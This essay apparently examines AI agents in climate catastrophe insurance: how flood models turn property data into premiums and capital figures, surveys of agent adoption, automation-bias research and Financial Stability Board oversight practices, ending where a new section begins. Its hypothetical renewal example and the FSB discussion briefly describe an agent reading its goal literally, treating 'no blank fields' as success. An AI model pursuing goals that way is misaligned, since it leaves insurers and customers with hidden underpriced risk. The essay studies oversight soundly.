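# Autonomous AI decisions in climate-related financial risk, and how to oversee them

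## How a climate hazard becomes a premium and a capital figure, and where agents act

Climate-related financial risk is the chance that floods, storms, wildfires and other weather disasters will cost money to those who insure, lend against or invest in property. Insurers estimate that risk with computer simulations, use the results to set premiums, and hold capital for years when claims far exceed the premiums collected. So far, people have made most of these decisions with a lot of help from software, but some firms have begun to pass parts of the work to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that plan steps, use tools and take actions towards a goal. In principle, an agent could renew a flood policy, run a loss model or move money between investments before anyone had looked at the decision.

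People disagree about how closely humans should supervise such agents. One group wants a person to approve every decision, another would set limits in advance and send people only the exceptions, a third would have software supervise the agents, and a fourth thinks existing rules and liability already cover the problem. Much of the disagreement depends on how an error in property data affects a price and then an insurer's solvency, so this section explains that process first.

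### From an address to a loss

A car insurer can set prices from past claims because accidents are frequent and next year's will look much like last year's. Hurricanes and great floods are too rare for this method. The draft *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, describes how the industry learned this from Hurricane Andrew. After the storm struck South Florida in 1992, modellers estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion, but insurers who managed their risk purely from historical claims did not believe the figure. The final cost was $15.5 billion, which helped push several insurers into insolvency.

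Catastrophe models, which gained ground after Hurricane Andrew, are simulations that combine hazard, exposed property, vulnerability and policy terms to estimate a distribution of losses. The Financial Protection Forum's introductory *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) explains that modellers simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events rather than forecast next year's weather. The final version of the regulators' primer, which NAIC adopted in August 2025 and attached to the minutes of its *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025), divides a catastrophe model into four modules. A $300,000 house near a river can show what each module does.

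The exposure module records the house's location, building type, insured value and policy terms. Software converts the address into coordinates and uses them to look up local facts such as ground elevation.

The hazard module contains a catalogue of simulated events, each with a strength, a path and a yearly probability. Each event also has a footprint, which gives its intensity at each location. For a flood, that can mean the water's depth, extent and speed. Suppose one simulated flood puts a metre of water in the house.

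The vulnerability module uses a curve to convert intensity into damage. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation for an open-source modelling platform, describes the curve as giving a mean damage ratio, which is the average share of a property's value that the event would destroy. If the ratio for a metre of water is 30%, a $300,000 property would suffer $90,000 of damage. The same water can damage two neighbouring houses quite differently, for reasons no modeller can capture, so the software uses a range of outcomes around the mean.

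The financial module applies the policy terms. With a $5,000 deductible and a limit well above the damage, the insurer pays $85,000. The software then repeats the calculation for every house and every event in the catalogue.

All of this depends on the property data, which have many gaps. Modellers have standard ways of filling them. If nobody recorded when a house was built, NAIC explains, the software can substitute a typical range of years for that kind of building in that area, drawn from the vendor's database. If an insurer knows only the total value of its property in a district, analysts can use preset assumptions to spread that total over individual points, a technique that the Financial Protection Forum also describes. These methods add uncertainty, and for some hazards they add a lot. NAIC points out that when the software can match an address only to a postcode or a city, it can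 only estimate local conditions, and that this matters most for floods and wildfires, where the hazard changes greatly over short distances. For example, one house can flood every decade while another a few metres higher never floods.

The process also involves human judgement. Two catastrophe models can give very different results from identical property data. Insurers therefore choose the settings that suit their business, adjust the output or blend several models, according to NAIC. An insurer could give any of these tasks to an agent.

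### From losses to a premium and a capital figure

After the simulation, the insurer has a long table of imaginary years with a total loss for each. Two numbers from that table do most of the work that follows. The simpler one is the average annual loss, the loss expected per year, averaged over all simulated years:

average annual loss = sum of the losses in all simulated years ÷ number of simulated years

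*Modeling Fundamentals*, from Verisk, a large commercial modelling firm, gives the same definition in statistical terms, as the mean of the loss distribution. NAIC treats the term as a synonym for "pure premium", the part of the price that covers only expected claims, and describes it as the most common measure in catastrophe pricing.

The other number comes from the worst years in the table. Sorting the simulated years by loss shows the share of years in which losses exceed any given amount, and plotting those shares gives an exceedance probability curve. The occurrence version of the curve covers the largest single event in each year. The aggregate version covers the year's total, which matters when three moderate storms cause as much loss as one severe storm. Insurers usually read either curve by return period, the inverse of the yearly probability that a loss is exceeded. A 1-in-200-year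 loss thus has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded each year, and in a table of 10,000 simulated years it is roughly the 50th worst. Two such years can come in a row, and the chance of at least one in any given decade is about 5%, though people often take the phrase to mean that such losses occur at regular 200-year intervals.

Two portfolios with the same average annual loss can require very different amounts of capital. One might lose exactly $10 million every year, while another loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining one. Both average $10 million a year. An insurer could cover the first portfolio's losses from its premium income, but the second would bankrupt it unless it had close to $1 billion in hand. These very large, rare losses are called tail losses, and they determine how much capital an insurer needs. They usually arise from accumulation, the build-up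 of insured property that one event could damage, such as a thousand houses on the same flood plain.

The premium has to reflect both numbers:

premium = average annual loss + charge for risk + expenses

Expenses cover staff, commissions, claims handling and the like. The charge for risk pays the investors whose capital stands behind the policies. Insurers calculate it in various ways. A common one multiplies the capital by the return that investors require on it:

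charge for risk = required return × capital

capital = 1-in-200-year loss − average annual loss

The calculation subtracts the average loss because the premium already covers it. It is a simplified version of the standard in the European Union's Solvency II rules, which require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5% probability, counting all its risks together and not only catastrophes. Other regulators and the rating agencies use their own thresholds.

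The all-or-nothing portfolio needs $990 million of capital. If investors want 6% a year on it, the charge for risk is $59.4 million, about six times the expected claims. Real charges are much lower because an insurer spreads the same capital across regions and hazards that seldom strike together, and passes some of the risk of extreme losses to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The insurer uses the same curve to decide how much reinsurance to buy.

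### Ten thousand renewals

An invented example shows how an agent could get this wrong without doing anything unusual. An insurer asks an AI agent to renew the policies on 10,000 homes. The true average annual loss is $1,000 per home for 9,000 of them and $3,000 per home for the other 1,000, which are on low ground near water. The insurer should therefore expect claims of $12 million a year.

The elevation data for the low-lying homes go missing, perhaps because a supplier changed a file format. The agent fills in the blanks with a typical elevation for the portfolio. The flood model now places those thousand homes on higher ground than they really occupy. The simulated water reaches them less often and less deeply, so their modelled flood risk looks like that of the other homes.

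| | Homes | True average annual loss per home | True total | Total in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary homes | 9,000 | $1,000 | $9 million | $9 million |
| Low-lying homes | 1,000 | $3,000 | $3 million | $1 million |
| Whole portfolio | 10,000 | $1,200 (mean) | $12 million | $10 million |

The portfolio total is too low by a sixth and the figure for the low-lying homes by two thirds, so the premiums for those homes are too low. The capital figure is also wrong, because the 1-in-200-year loss comes from the same simulated years as the average. Nobody can work out the size of that error from the missing $2 million alone, because it depends on how many of the low-lying homes would flood in the same event.

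The agent's repair is close to normal practice. Catastrophe modelling software routinely fills gaps with typical values, and a human analyst in a hurry might have done the same. The repair went wrong because the data were not missing at random, and the blanks fell on the homes for which a typical value was most wrong. An agent, however, can fill the gap, run the model, calculate 10,000 prices and send 10,000 offers in one sequence, with no handover between departments at which a colleague might ask why a thousand houses by a river all stand at the same height.

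### Where the agent acts and where a person can step in

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes an agent as a system that receives a goal and breaks it into smaller tasks. The agent chooses and calls tools, such as databases or other models, and revises its approach after checking the intermediate results. For the 10,000 homes, the goal might be to renew every policy by the end of the month, and the tools would be a property database, a flood model and the insurer's pricing system.

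Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) use "agentic" more narrowly in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*. They built an experimental agent for small-business insurance that follows a defined series of steps and sorts each application into accept, reject or refer to a person. They say its value lies in making decisions more structured and easier to inspect, and expressly not in giving the model independent authority. In their sketch of how agents might help with pricing, actuaries keep full authority over the rates. A firm with a system like theirs and a firm with a much freer agent could both truthfully tell a survey that they use "agentic AI", which is a reason to read adoption figures with care.

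A person can enter the process at several points. Under per-decision review, a person approves or rejects each decision before it takes effect, so an underwriter would check all 10,000 renewals before any offer went out. Under exception handling, the agent acts alone within set limits and passes other cases to a person. The insurer might let it renew any home whose premium moves by less than 10% and send the rest to an underwriter. In later audit, a person examines decisions, usually a sample, after they have taken effect and customers already hold their policies. Under full autonomy, the agent decides every case, and no person approves its decisions before they take effect. Later audit can be combined with any of the other three arrangements. An insurer can also use different arrangements for different decisions, such as exception handling for home renewals and per-decision review for reinsurance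 purchases.

Before choosing, the insurer has to settle what counts as a decision. In the example, the agent made one choice about missing elevations and then 10,000 choices about premiums. The mistake was in the first choice, and an oversight rule written for premiums would not cover it. An agent can act in at least four places in the chain: repairing property data, choosing and running models, quoting prices, and committing capital or buying reinsurance. These differ greatly in scale. Quoting prices involves thousands of decisions, each of which might cost a few hundred dollars if wrong, whereas an insurer may buy its main reinsurance cover once a year.

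### What insurers have handed over

The most useful counts of actual AI use come from two surveys, neither of which was designed to measure climate decisions. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the European Union's insurance supervisor, published its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) in February 2026, with answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries. EIOPA (2026) reported in its own summary that nearly two thirds were already using generative AI, but most were still testing whether their ideas could work. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports, drafting emails and contracts, writing code, and helping underwriters.

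Nearly all of that is assistance, in which software prepares material and a person makes the decision. Lehtmets (2026), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, reports that the survey found "assisted" uses under human oversight to be dominant, and expects a shift towards more autonomous systems in the medium term. He notes that the data date from summer 2025, so they are well over a year old.

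Insurers in the survey listed 957 uses of generative AI, of which 84 (about 9%) were agentic, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Of the 84, 49 dealt with customers and 35 with back-office work, and most were at an early stage. Even if each came from a different company, at most a quarter of the insurers surveyed reported an agentic use.

EIOPA's categories do not separate those of the 84 that work by exception from those that work with full autonomy. EIOPA distinguishes tools that respond to a person's prompts, assistants that produce a complete output, such as a contract, for a person to validate, and agents that run with little or no human intervention. An assistant is under per-decision review if a person validates every output, but an agent with "minimal" intervention could be working by exception or almost entirely on its own. The public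 figures are therefore least informative about approval by exception, which is probably the arrangement most insurers would try next.

Some autonomous applications are in use. DLA Piper mentions chatbots that give customers information about claims and systems that summarise phone calls. These can annoy or mislead a customer, but they do not set a flood premium or commit capital. In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, the lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026) read the same survey as showing limited appetite for letting agents act autonomously, and they warn clients that doing so outside very closely controlled situations would be bold compared with the rest of the market.

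The Cambridge figures suggest much wider adoption. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms of all sorts, along with AI vendors and regulators. It found that 52% of the firms were at least piloting agentic AI, with 29% at the pilot stage and 23% beyond it. Part of the gap with the European survey arises because the Cambridge survey counts firms, while the European one counts uses of AI. A firm with ten AI projects, one of them an agent in testing, counts fully towards the Cambridge total, but only a tenth of its projects count as agentic in a tally of uses. The samples also differ, since insurers are a minority in the Cambridge one, which includes 203 fintechs. The Centre warns that smaller firms make up a relatively high share of its sample, that participation was voluntary, and that the answers are self-assessments.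 Its report also cites a survey by NVIDIA, which sells the chips such systems run on, in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production.

Environmental and climate risk came last among the 28 uses of AI in finance covered by the Cambridge survey, with 9.1% of firms piloting AI for it and 3.4% having deployed it. The 3.4% represents 11 firms and includes AI of every kind, not just agents. It may miss some relevant work, since an insurer that uses AI to price flood cover could have reported it under insurance risk and underwriting, where 66 firms said they were piloting or using AI. Even so, agents are not yet running the world's flood and wildfire insurance. The Centre cites outside research that attributes the low adoption to regulatory uncertainty, heavy demands for data and infrastructure, and doubts about reliability.

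Both surveys predate the agents on sale at the end of 2026, so they probably understate current use. More recent or more specific information comes mostly from companies with something to sell. Cavadini and Bassi (2026), who work for the broker and consultancy WTW, write in *The impact of Generative AI on insurance analytics* that the company's pricing software, Radar 5, puts automation at the core of the pricing process "while maintaining human control". That phrase could mean that people approve each price or that they set the limits once, and the distinction matters for oversight. In the United Kingdom, the trade association techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) reports live deployments of generative and agentic AI in finance, including insurance. Its member organisations, including technology suppliers, submitted the cases, so the report is a poor source of information about failures.

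In February 2026, the US insurer State Farm became a launch partner for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing agents inside companies. According to Lehtmets, State Farm said it wanted to strengthen the capabilities of its "agents and employees" in customer service. "Agents" here may well mean the people who sell its policies. None of these announcements describes an AI agent that sets catastrophe premiums or moves capital without a person's approval.

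Firms expect to go further. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 81% of them thought that agentic AI would be "meaningfully achieved" by 2030. Firms were also more likely than regulators to name the loss of human oversight as a leading risk of AI (55% against 42%).

### The public record of failures

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a large climate-related loss that investigators have traced to an AI agent acting without review. This is mildly reassuring at best, because few agents are in a position to cause such a loss, and an error in catastrophe pricing can go unnoticed for a long time. If it takes a 1-in-200-year flood to expose the fault in the 10,000-home portfolio, there is a 99.5% chance that the first year passes without one and a 95% chance that the first decade does. Even if a 1-in-20-year flood were enough, there would be a 95% chance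 of not seeing one in the first year.

Even after the flood, someone would have to connect the losses to the agent. Claims above the modelled figure look at first like bad luck or a weakness in the catastrophe model, both of which are common even when no agent is involved. To find the real cause, an investigator would need a reason to look for it and a record of the agent's steps detailed enough to show that it had filled in a thousand elevations. The insurer would then have to be willing to publish the result.

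Without a documented disaster, the debate relies on several kinds of indirect evidence. One is simulation, which lets researchers test agents on insurance decisions without risking anyone's money. Richardson and colleagues compared three systems on synthetic applications for small-business policies: a language model alone, a model that could look up passages in the underwriting guidebook, and an agent that also checked outside data and worked through the rules step by step. The agent did best overall. Its biggest gains came in cases that needed several steps of reasoning and in those with missing information, where the extra checks helped it avoid approving applications without adequate grounds. This suggests that an insurer could design an agent to refer missing data to a person, whereas the agent in the elevation example filled it in. But the researchers wrote the applications, so they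 knew what was missing. An insurer doesn't have that knowledge of a live portfolio, and when earlier software has already filled a gap with a plausible number, the number looks like real data.

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with known answers, used to measure how often a model gets financial or analytical work right. They are useful for comparing systems, but much less useful for assessing what happens when one wrong value feeds into thousands of later decisions. Experiments on people who check a machine's output help indicate whether a reviewer would have caught the mistake, though they often involve participants who aren't underwriters and machines that aren't agents.

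Automated systems that predate agents, including pricing algorithms, trading programs and the catastrophe models themselves, also provide evidence, because their failures involved real money and left records. These systems couldn't improvise a repair as an agent can, so their failures are better evidence of how errors spread through a firm or a market than of how often an agent would introduce one. Hurricane Andrew is partly relevant too, even though people made the decisions, because many insurers had relied on the same kind of historical data, with the same gap, and discovered it in the same week.

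## The case for human approval of each decision, and whether reviewers catch errors

The simplest protection against an error like the one in the elevation data is to have a person approve every decision before it takes effect. Many people in insurance say they want this. *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026) takes its title from Justin Camara, the new head of the US business of CFC, a specialist insurer. CFC's transformation chief, Louisa Doswell, says in *CFC transformation chief on making change work for brokers* (Davis, 2026) that every quote there still needs an underwriter. At Hiscox, another insurer, AI shows underwriters more data about each risk but they still decide, according to Mike Maletsky, a vice-president there, in *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human* (Davis, 2026). *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*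 (Davis, 2026) reports similar views about claims, including those that follow catastrophes.

The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for those who calculate premiums and reserves, has given similar advice. Its 2024 primer on generative AI recommends using such systems to support actuarial judgement rather than for full automation, according to *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*.

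All of these people do work that an agent might take over, so they have an interest in the answer, but they also know the work better than anyone else. Current practice mostly matches their view. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) notes that full automation remains rare in commercial underwriting, and attributes to NAIC the principle that AI should inform human decisions and not replace them.

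### Why a person should decide

The most common argument for human approval concerns responsibility. Big I New York, a trade association for insurance agents, argues in *AI in Insurance Underwriting* that people should review serious decisions because "accountability has to live somewhere", not because they are always more accurate. An underwriter who signs off a price can be identified, answers to a manager and often has a professional licence to lose. The Actuary's *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* makes a related economic point, taken from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's book *Power and Prediction*. As prediction gets cheaper, judgement about how to use a prediction becomes more valuable, and the person who exercises that judgement is accountable for the decision.

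Customers also need a person they can appeal to. In an interview published by the Insurance Institute (2025), Sam Chapman, who leads CFC's technology team in Canada, worries about systems that refuse to insure people, or decline to renew their policies, without any human interaction. He says such a person might be unable to get car insurance at all. Srivathsan Karanai Margan, a consultant at Tata Consultancy Services, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Managing the Risks From Thinking Machines* that an appeal is meaningful only if a qualified human reviews the decision and has the authority to change it. However, an appeal comes after the decision, so a firm could offer one without having a person approve each decision in advance.

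An underwriter may also know things that aren't in the database, such as that the council rebuilt a flood wall last spring, or that the owner of a house near a forest has let the brush grow up to the porch. The agent can use such facts only if someone has recorded them where it can access them.

Finally, approval in advance stops a mistake before it becomes expensive to fix. Once a customer accepts an offer, the insurer usually has to honour the price for the rest of the year. Investments can also be hard to reverse. The US property company Zillow already owned thousands of houses when it found that it had overpaid for them. Margan calls a qualified expert's ability to review and override an agent the primary safeguard against silent systemic error, particularly when errors spread quickly.

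The arguments about responsibility and appeal would hold even if reviewers were no better than the agent at spotting mistakes, though holding someone responsible is much less valuable when that person had no realistic chance of seeing the problem. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The argument about stopping mistakes early fails if reviewers don't spot them, and the argument about missing information depends on reviewers speaking up when they know something the agent doesn't.

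### What happens when people check a machine

No published experiment seems to have measured how many errors underwriters catch when they review an AI agent's flood or wildfire premiums. The evidence comes from other work, mostly with software simpler than an agent, and much of it is discouraging.

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In simulated flying tasks, Skitka and colleagues (1999) found that people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes that experiment and one by Green and Chen (2019), who gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. It reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate,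 because participants anchored on the number, and that racial disparities widened in some conditions.

Medical studies have measured more clearly whether reviewers catch errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, and 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct score about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists also had the whole image in front of them, whereas an underwriter looking at a plausible elevation for a riverside house would have less to go on unless the screen also showed a map.

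*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that good AI support raised doctors' accuracy in diagnosing skin lesions from 64% to 77%. When the researchers made the AI give wrong answers, accuracy fell for specialists as well as beginners. The doctors gained from the advice because they trusted it, and it's hard to see how they could have kept the gain while distrusting only the bad advice.

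Reviewers may miss more errors as agents improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters who got the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those who got the worse one. People also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), people looked for tools in images resembling X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An underwriter who has approved 400 sensible renewals in a row is in much the same position as the people who rarely saw a tool.

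*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest summary but now two years old, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people working without AI, which is a less strict comparison. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

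For an insurer, that last finding suggests assigning reviewers to cases where underwriters still outperform the agent, perhaps unusual buildings, and not to routine ones. I would be careful about going further, as should an insurer, because the experiments measured average accuracy.

A reviewer who makes many prices slightly worse but stops one ruinous mistake could still be worth having, and none of these studies was designed to detect that benefit.

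*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one, showing people arguments for both possible answers helped them when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In the other, people who did their own research online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was incorrect. The paper also re-examined earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that the human judges had probably done well because they had information the models lacked. This supports the argument about information missing from the database, but this human advantage shrinks as agents gain access to more data.

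*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitude to AI mattered more than any demographic trait, with sceptical people catching errors more reliably than people who liked AI. Neither result comes from insurance, but the first should worry any insurer whose software lets an underwriter approve a price with one click but requires a written explanation for a rejection.

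In insurance, the evidence on whether reviewers catch errors is mostly opinion. Kate Della Mora, chief executive of CFC Underwriting, answered "Yes, 100%" when asked at an industry event whether she worried about junior staff relying too much on AI (Urosevic, 2025, *'Garbage in, garbage out'*).

The newest research on the actuarial profession comes from the Foresight Project, which the Society of Actuaries' research institute runs with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Society of Actuaries (2026) announced the project's first report on 1 December 2026. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the study found governance frameworks built for deterministic models to be under strain from the outputs of generative AI. A deterministic model always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so a firm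 can test it thoroughly, approve it and then mostly leave it alone. Generative AI can give a different answer on a second run. This makes approval of the system less informative and checking each output more attractive, but it also moves work from the people who validate models to the people who review decisions. The research is exploratory, so it is better evidence that this strain exists than of how many errors reviewers miss.

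### The cost of looking at everything

Suppose an underwriter needs 15 minutes to check one renewal properly. Checking the 10,000 homes in the earlier example would then take 2,500 hours a year. Suppose also, using round numbers for illustration, that a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year and costs the insurer $60 an hour. The total cost of review then depends almost entirely on how often the agent changes its prices.

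| How often the agent reprices | Review hours per year | Full-time staff | Review cost per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 2,500 | 1.4 | $15 |
| Monthly | 30,000 | 17 | $180 |
| Weekly | 130,000 | 72 | $780 |

Cost is a weak objection to human review if prices change only at yearly renewal. A $15 review is just over 1% of the $1,200 in claims that the insurer expects from the average home. Reviewing a new price every week would cost 65% of expected claims, which no insurer could pass on to customers. But home policies usually run for a year, so weekly repricing would mostly affect quotes to new customers, and the insurer would only need to review the quotes that people requested.

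Review costs $150,000 a year, and the elevation error left premiums about $2 million short of expected claims. In a year when such an error occurs, review pays for itself if it has at least a 7.5% chance of catching it. If such an error occurs once every ten years, the chance must be at least 75%, which is demanding given how the radiologists performed. This calculation leaves out the error in the capital figure, which could be worth much more, and any smaller mistakes that reviewers catch.

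Fifteen minutes is also a generous assumption. A tired underwriter who spends one minute on each file would finish all 10,000 in 167 hours, and the records would show the same 10,000 approvals. More complicated outputs need far longer than 15 minutes. Tom Durkin, head of insurance consulting at LCP, observes in *A human in the loop* that AI can generate actuarial models in minutes that take days to review properly. If an agent builds one new model a day and each needs three days of checking, a single reviewer falls two days further behind every day. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a similar warning from the broker Lockton that human safeguards lose their effectiveness as transactions become autonomous.

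*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that research on automation describes a trade-off between automation bias and doing everything oneself. A reviewer who checks a price thoroughly enough to be independent of the agent has more or less priced the house again, so the insurer is paying for the work twice.

### Making review better

Several defenders of human approval have proposed remedies for rubber-stamping, such as rewarding reviewers for finding faults, or at least judging them on accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that participants made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. That is decent evidence for the principle, although it comes from a laboratory. An insurer that judges underwriters by the number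 of files they close rewards speed instead. Paying a bonus for every fault found may lead reviewers to reject good prices, so the insurer would also need to count false alarms.

Durkin suggests testing the review process by checking whether reviewers spot known errors in test cases. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the insurer plants 50 errors among the renewals and the underwriters catch 40, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 67% to 89%. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a later study, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback.

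An insurer that tests its reviewers with planted errors can only plant errors it has thought of. Underwriters might catch every misplaced decimal point and still miss a plausible but false elevation, in which case an 80% detection rate would not measure their ability to catch the mistake that matters. A test with false elevations would probably show quickly that reviewers need an independent map on the screen, and that finding might be more useful than the detection rate.

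Durkin also proposes changing what people review. AI would help build reusable actuarial components, which people would test carefully once and then use within defined boundaries, instead of validating a new model each time. Reviewers need the time and authority to disagree, and should be free to challenge the options the AI presents rather than just choose between them. He is less sure about the long term, because actuaries who spend their careers reviewing models instead of building them may never gain the experience to challenge one confidently. His proposals are sensible and informed by knowledge of the work, but he offers no measurements of how well they perform.

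The most popular remedy is to review only the most important decisions. Big I New York would let software handle routine renewals on straightforward risks and require a human step for refusals, significant restrictions of cover and material premium increases. If 5% of the 10,000 homes needed that step, reviewing them at 15 minutes a file would take 125 hours instead of 2,500, and underwriters would have time to spend an hour on each file. The experiments give this some indirect support, since people miss more problems when problems are rare, and a well-chosen 5% should contain a higher share of them.

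But the cases chosen for review have to suit the kind of error the insurer wants to catch. Big I New York's list protects customers from harsh treatment, whereas the faulty elevations made flood cover too cheap, and customers don't appeal against a low price. If last year's premiums were right, the low-lying homes would show a steep fall in price, and a rule that flagged large changes in either direction would catch them. It would miss homes that were new to the insurer, or whose elevations were already wrong the year before. Whichever rule it uses, an insurer that reviews 500 of 10,000 renewals lets the agent decide the other 9,500, and relies on the rule for much of the checking that reviewers used to do.

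## The case for limits set in advance, with people handling exceptions

An insurer that sends only some renewals to an underwriter has already decided what its AI agent may do without human review. Supporters of exception handling think people should put most of their effort into this decision. In their view, people should set limits in advance on which prices an agent may quote, which data it may alter and how much money it may move, and then handle whatever falls outside those limits.

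The best argument for setting limits in advance is that people can give a limit more attention than they can give each case. A manager sets a limit once, with time to consult colleagues and test it on last year's renewals, while an underwriter on the four-hundredth file of the day has no time for either. Limits also make someone with real control responsible, such as whoever allowed the agent to fill in missing elevations.

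One large bank already works in roughly this way, according to the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The bank's agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. Analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect, but they don't approve each of the millions of payments the bank processes daily. The agent has had a part in 75% of the rules that the bank uses against card fraud. It also helped to reduce the bank's fraud losses by more than a fifth in the first six months of financial year 2026.

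That evidence comes from live use, but in a business where mistakes show quickly. When a bad fraud rule blocks people's cards, they complain the same day, whereas underpriced flood risk can go unnoticed for decades.

The FSB draft also describes a large insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. Software now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews it. If each review took 15 minutes, the team would spend 1,000 hours a month checking drafts that the software produced in 50. An insurer in that position has an obvious reason to ask which drafts need human review.

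### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The FSB draft lists six common forms of human oversight and leaves firms to choose among them based on the stakes, the risk and what is technically feasible. The right-hand column below applies each form to the earlier example of 10,000 home renewals.

| Form of oversight | What people do | In the renewal example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | An underwriter checks all 10,000 prices |
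| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while software helps them monitor | Software flags a cluster of odd prices and an underwriter investigates |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | An underwriter handles the homes with missing data |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy to allow and set guardrails | Management forbids the agent to fill in elevations |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or reduce its autonomy | The insurer stops all offers |
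| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct outcomes | A customer disputes a premium |

Exception handling, as the term is used here, combines human-in-command oversight, in which people set the limits, with human-on-the-loop oversight, in which people deal with cases outside those limits. The FSB considers human approval of every decision suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives health insurance claims as an example. By that test, a person should also approve an insurer's main reinsurance purchase.

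The FSB doubts that people can monitor agents in real time. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them, and such monitoring becomes impractical as firms use more agents. The draft therefore relies heavily on boundaries. Firms define actions that an agent must never take and actions that need a person's approval at a checkpoint, including any step outside the agent's original scope. They give each agent only the permissions its task requires. One or two people must approve transactions above a certain value, and a person, not the agent, operates the payment system.

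The draft also recommends detailed logs, which may cover the tools and data an agent used, its reasoning at each decision point, and how it interpreted success. In the elevation example, a log showing that the agent had treated "no blank fields" as success would help an investigator understand the fault quickly.

Firms should monitor the reviewers too. The FSB suggests investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, or override them so often that the agent must be badly out of line with the firm's aims. However, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless reviewing. If 1% of the cases sent to a reviewer are faulty, a perfect reviewer still has a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row, because none of them happened to be faulty. Planting known errors would distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones much sooner.

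The final report, published on 15 October 2026, takes a firmer line than the June draft. It calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The draft already included approval checkpoints and triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another, so the change seems to be in emphasis rather than method. The report still recommends that people handle exceptions, with more cases counting as exceptions when the stakes are high.

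DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the revisions since June also cover documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The practices remain voluntary, but the law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicted that even the draft would probably influence how supervisors behave.

The FSB also dropped its June suggestion to adapt personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The final version instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as The Express Tribune reports. The change is sensible, because employees understand limits that may have to be written down for an agent. If a manager asks for every policy to be renewed by the end of the month, an employee knows that this doesn't mean at any price.

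### Authority that insurers already delegate

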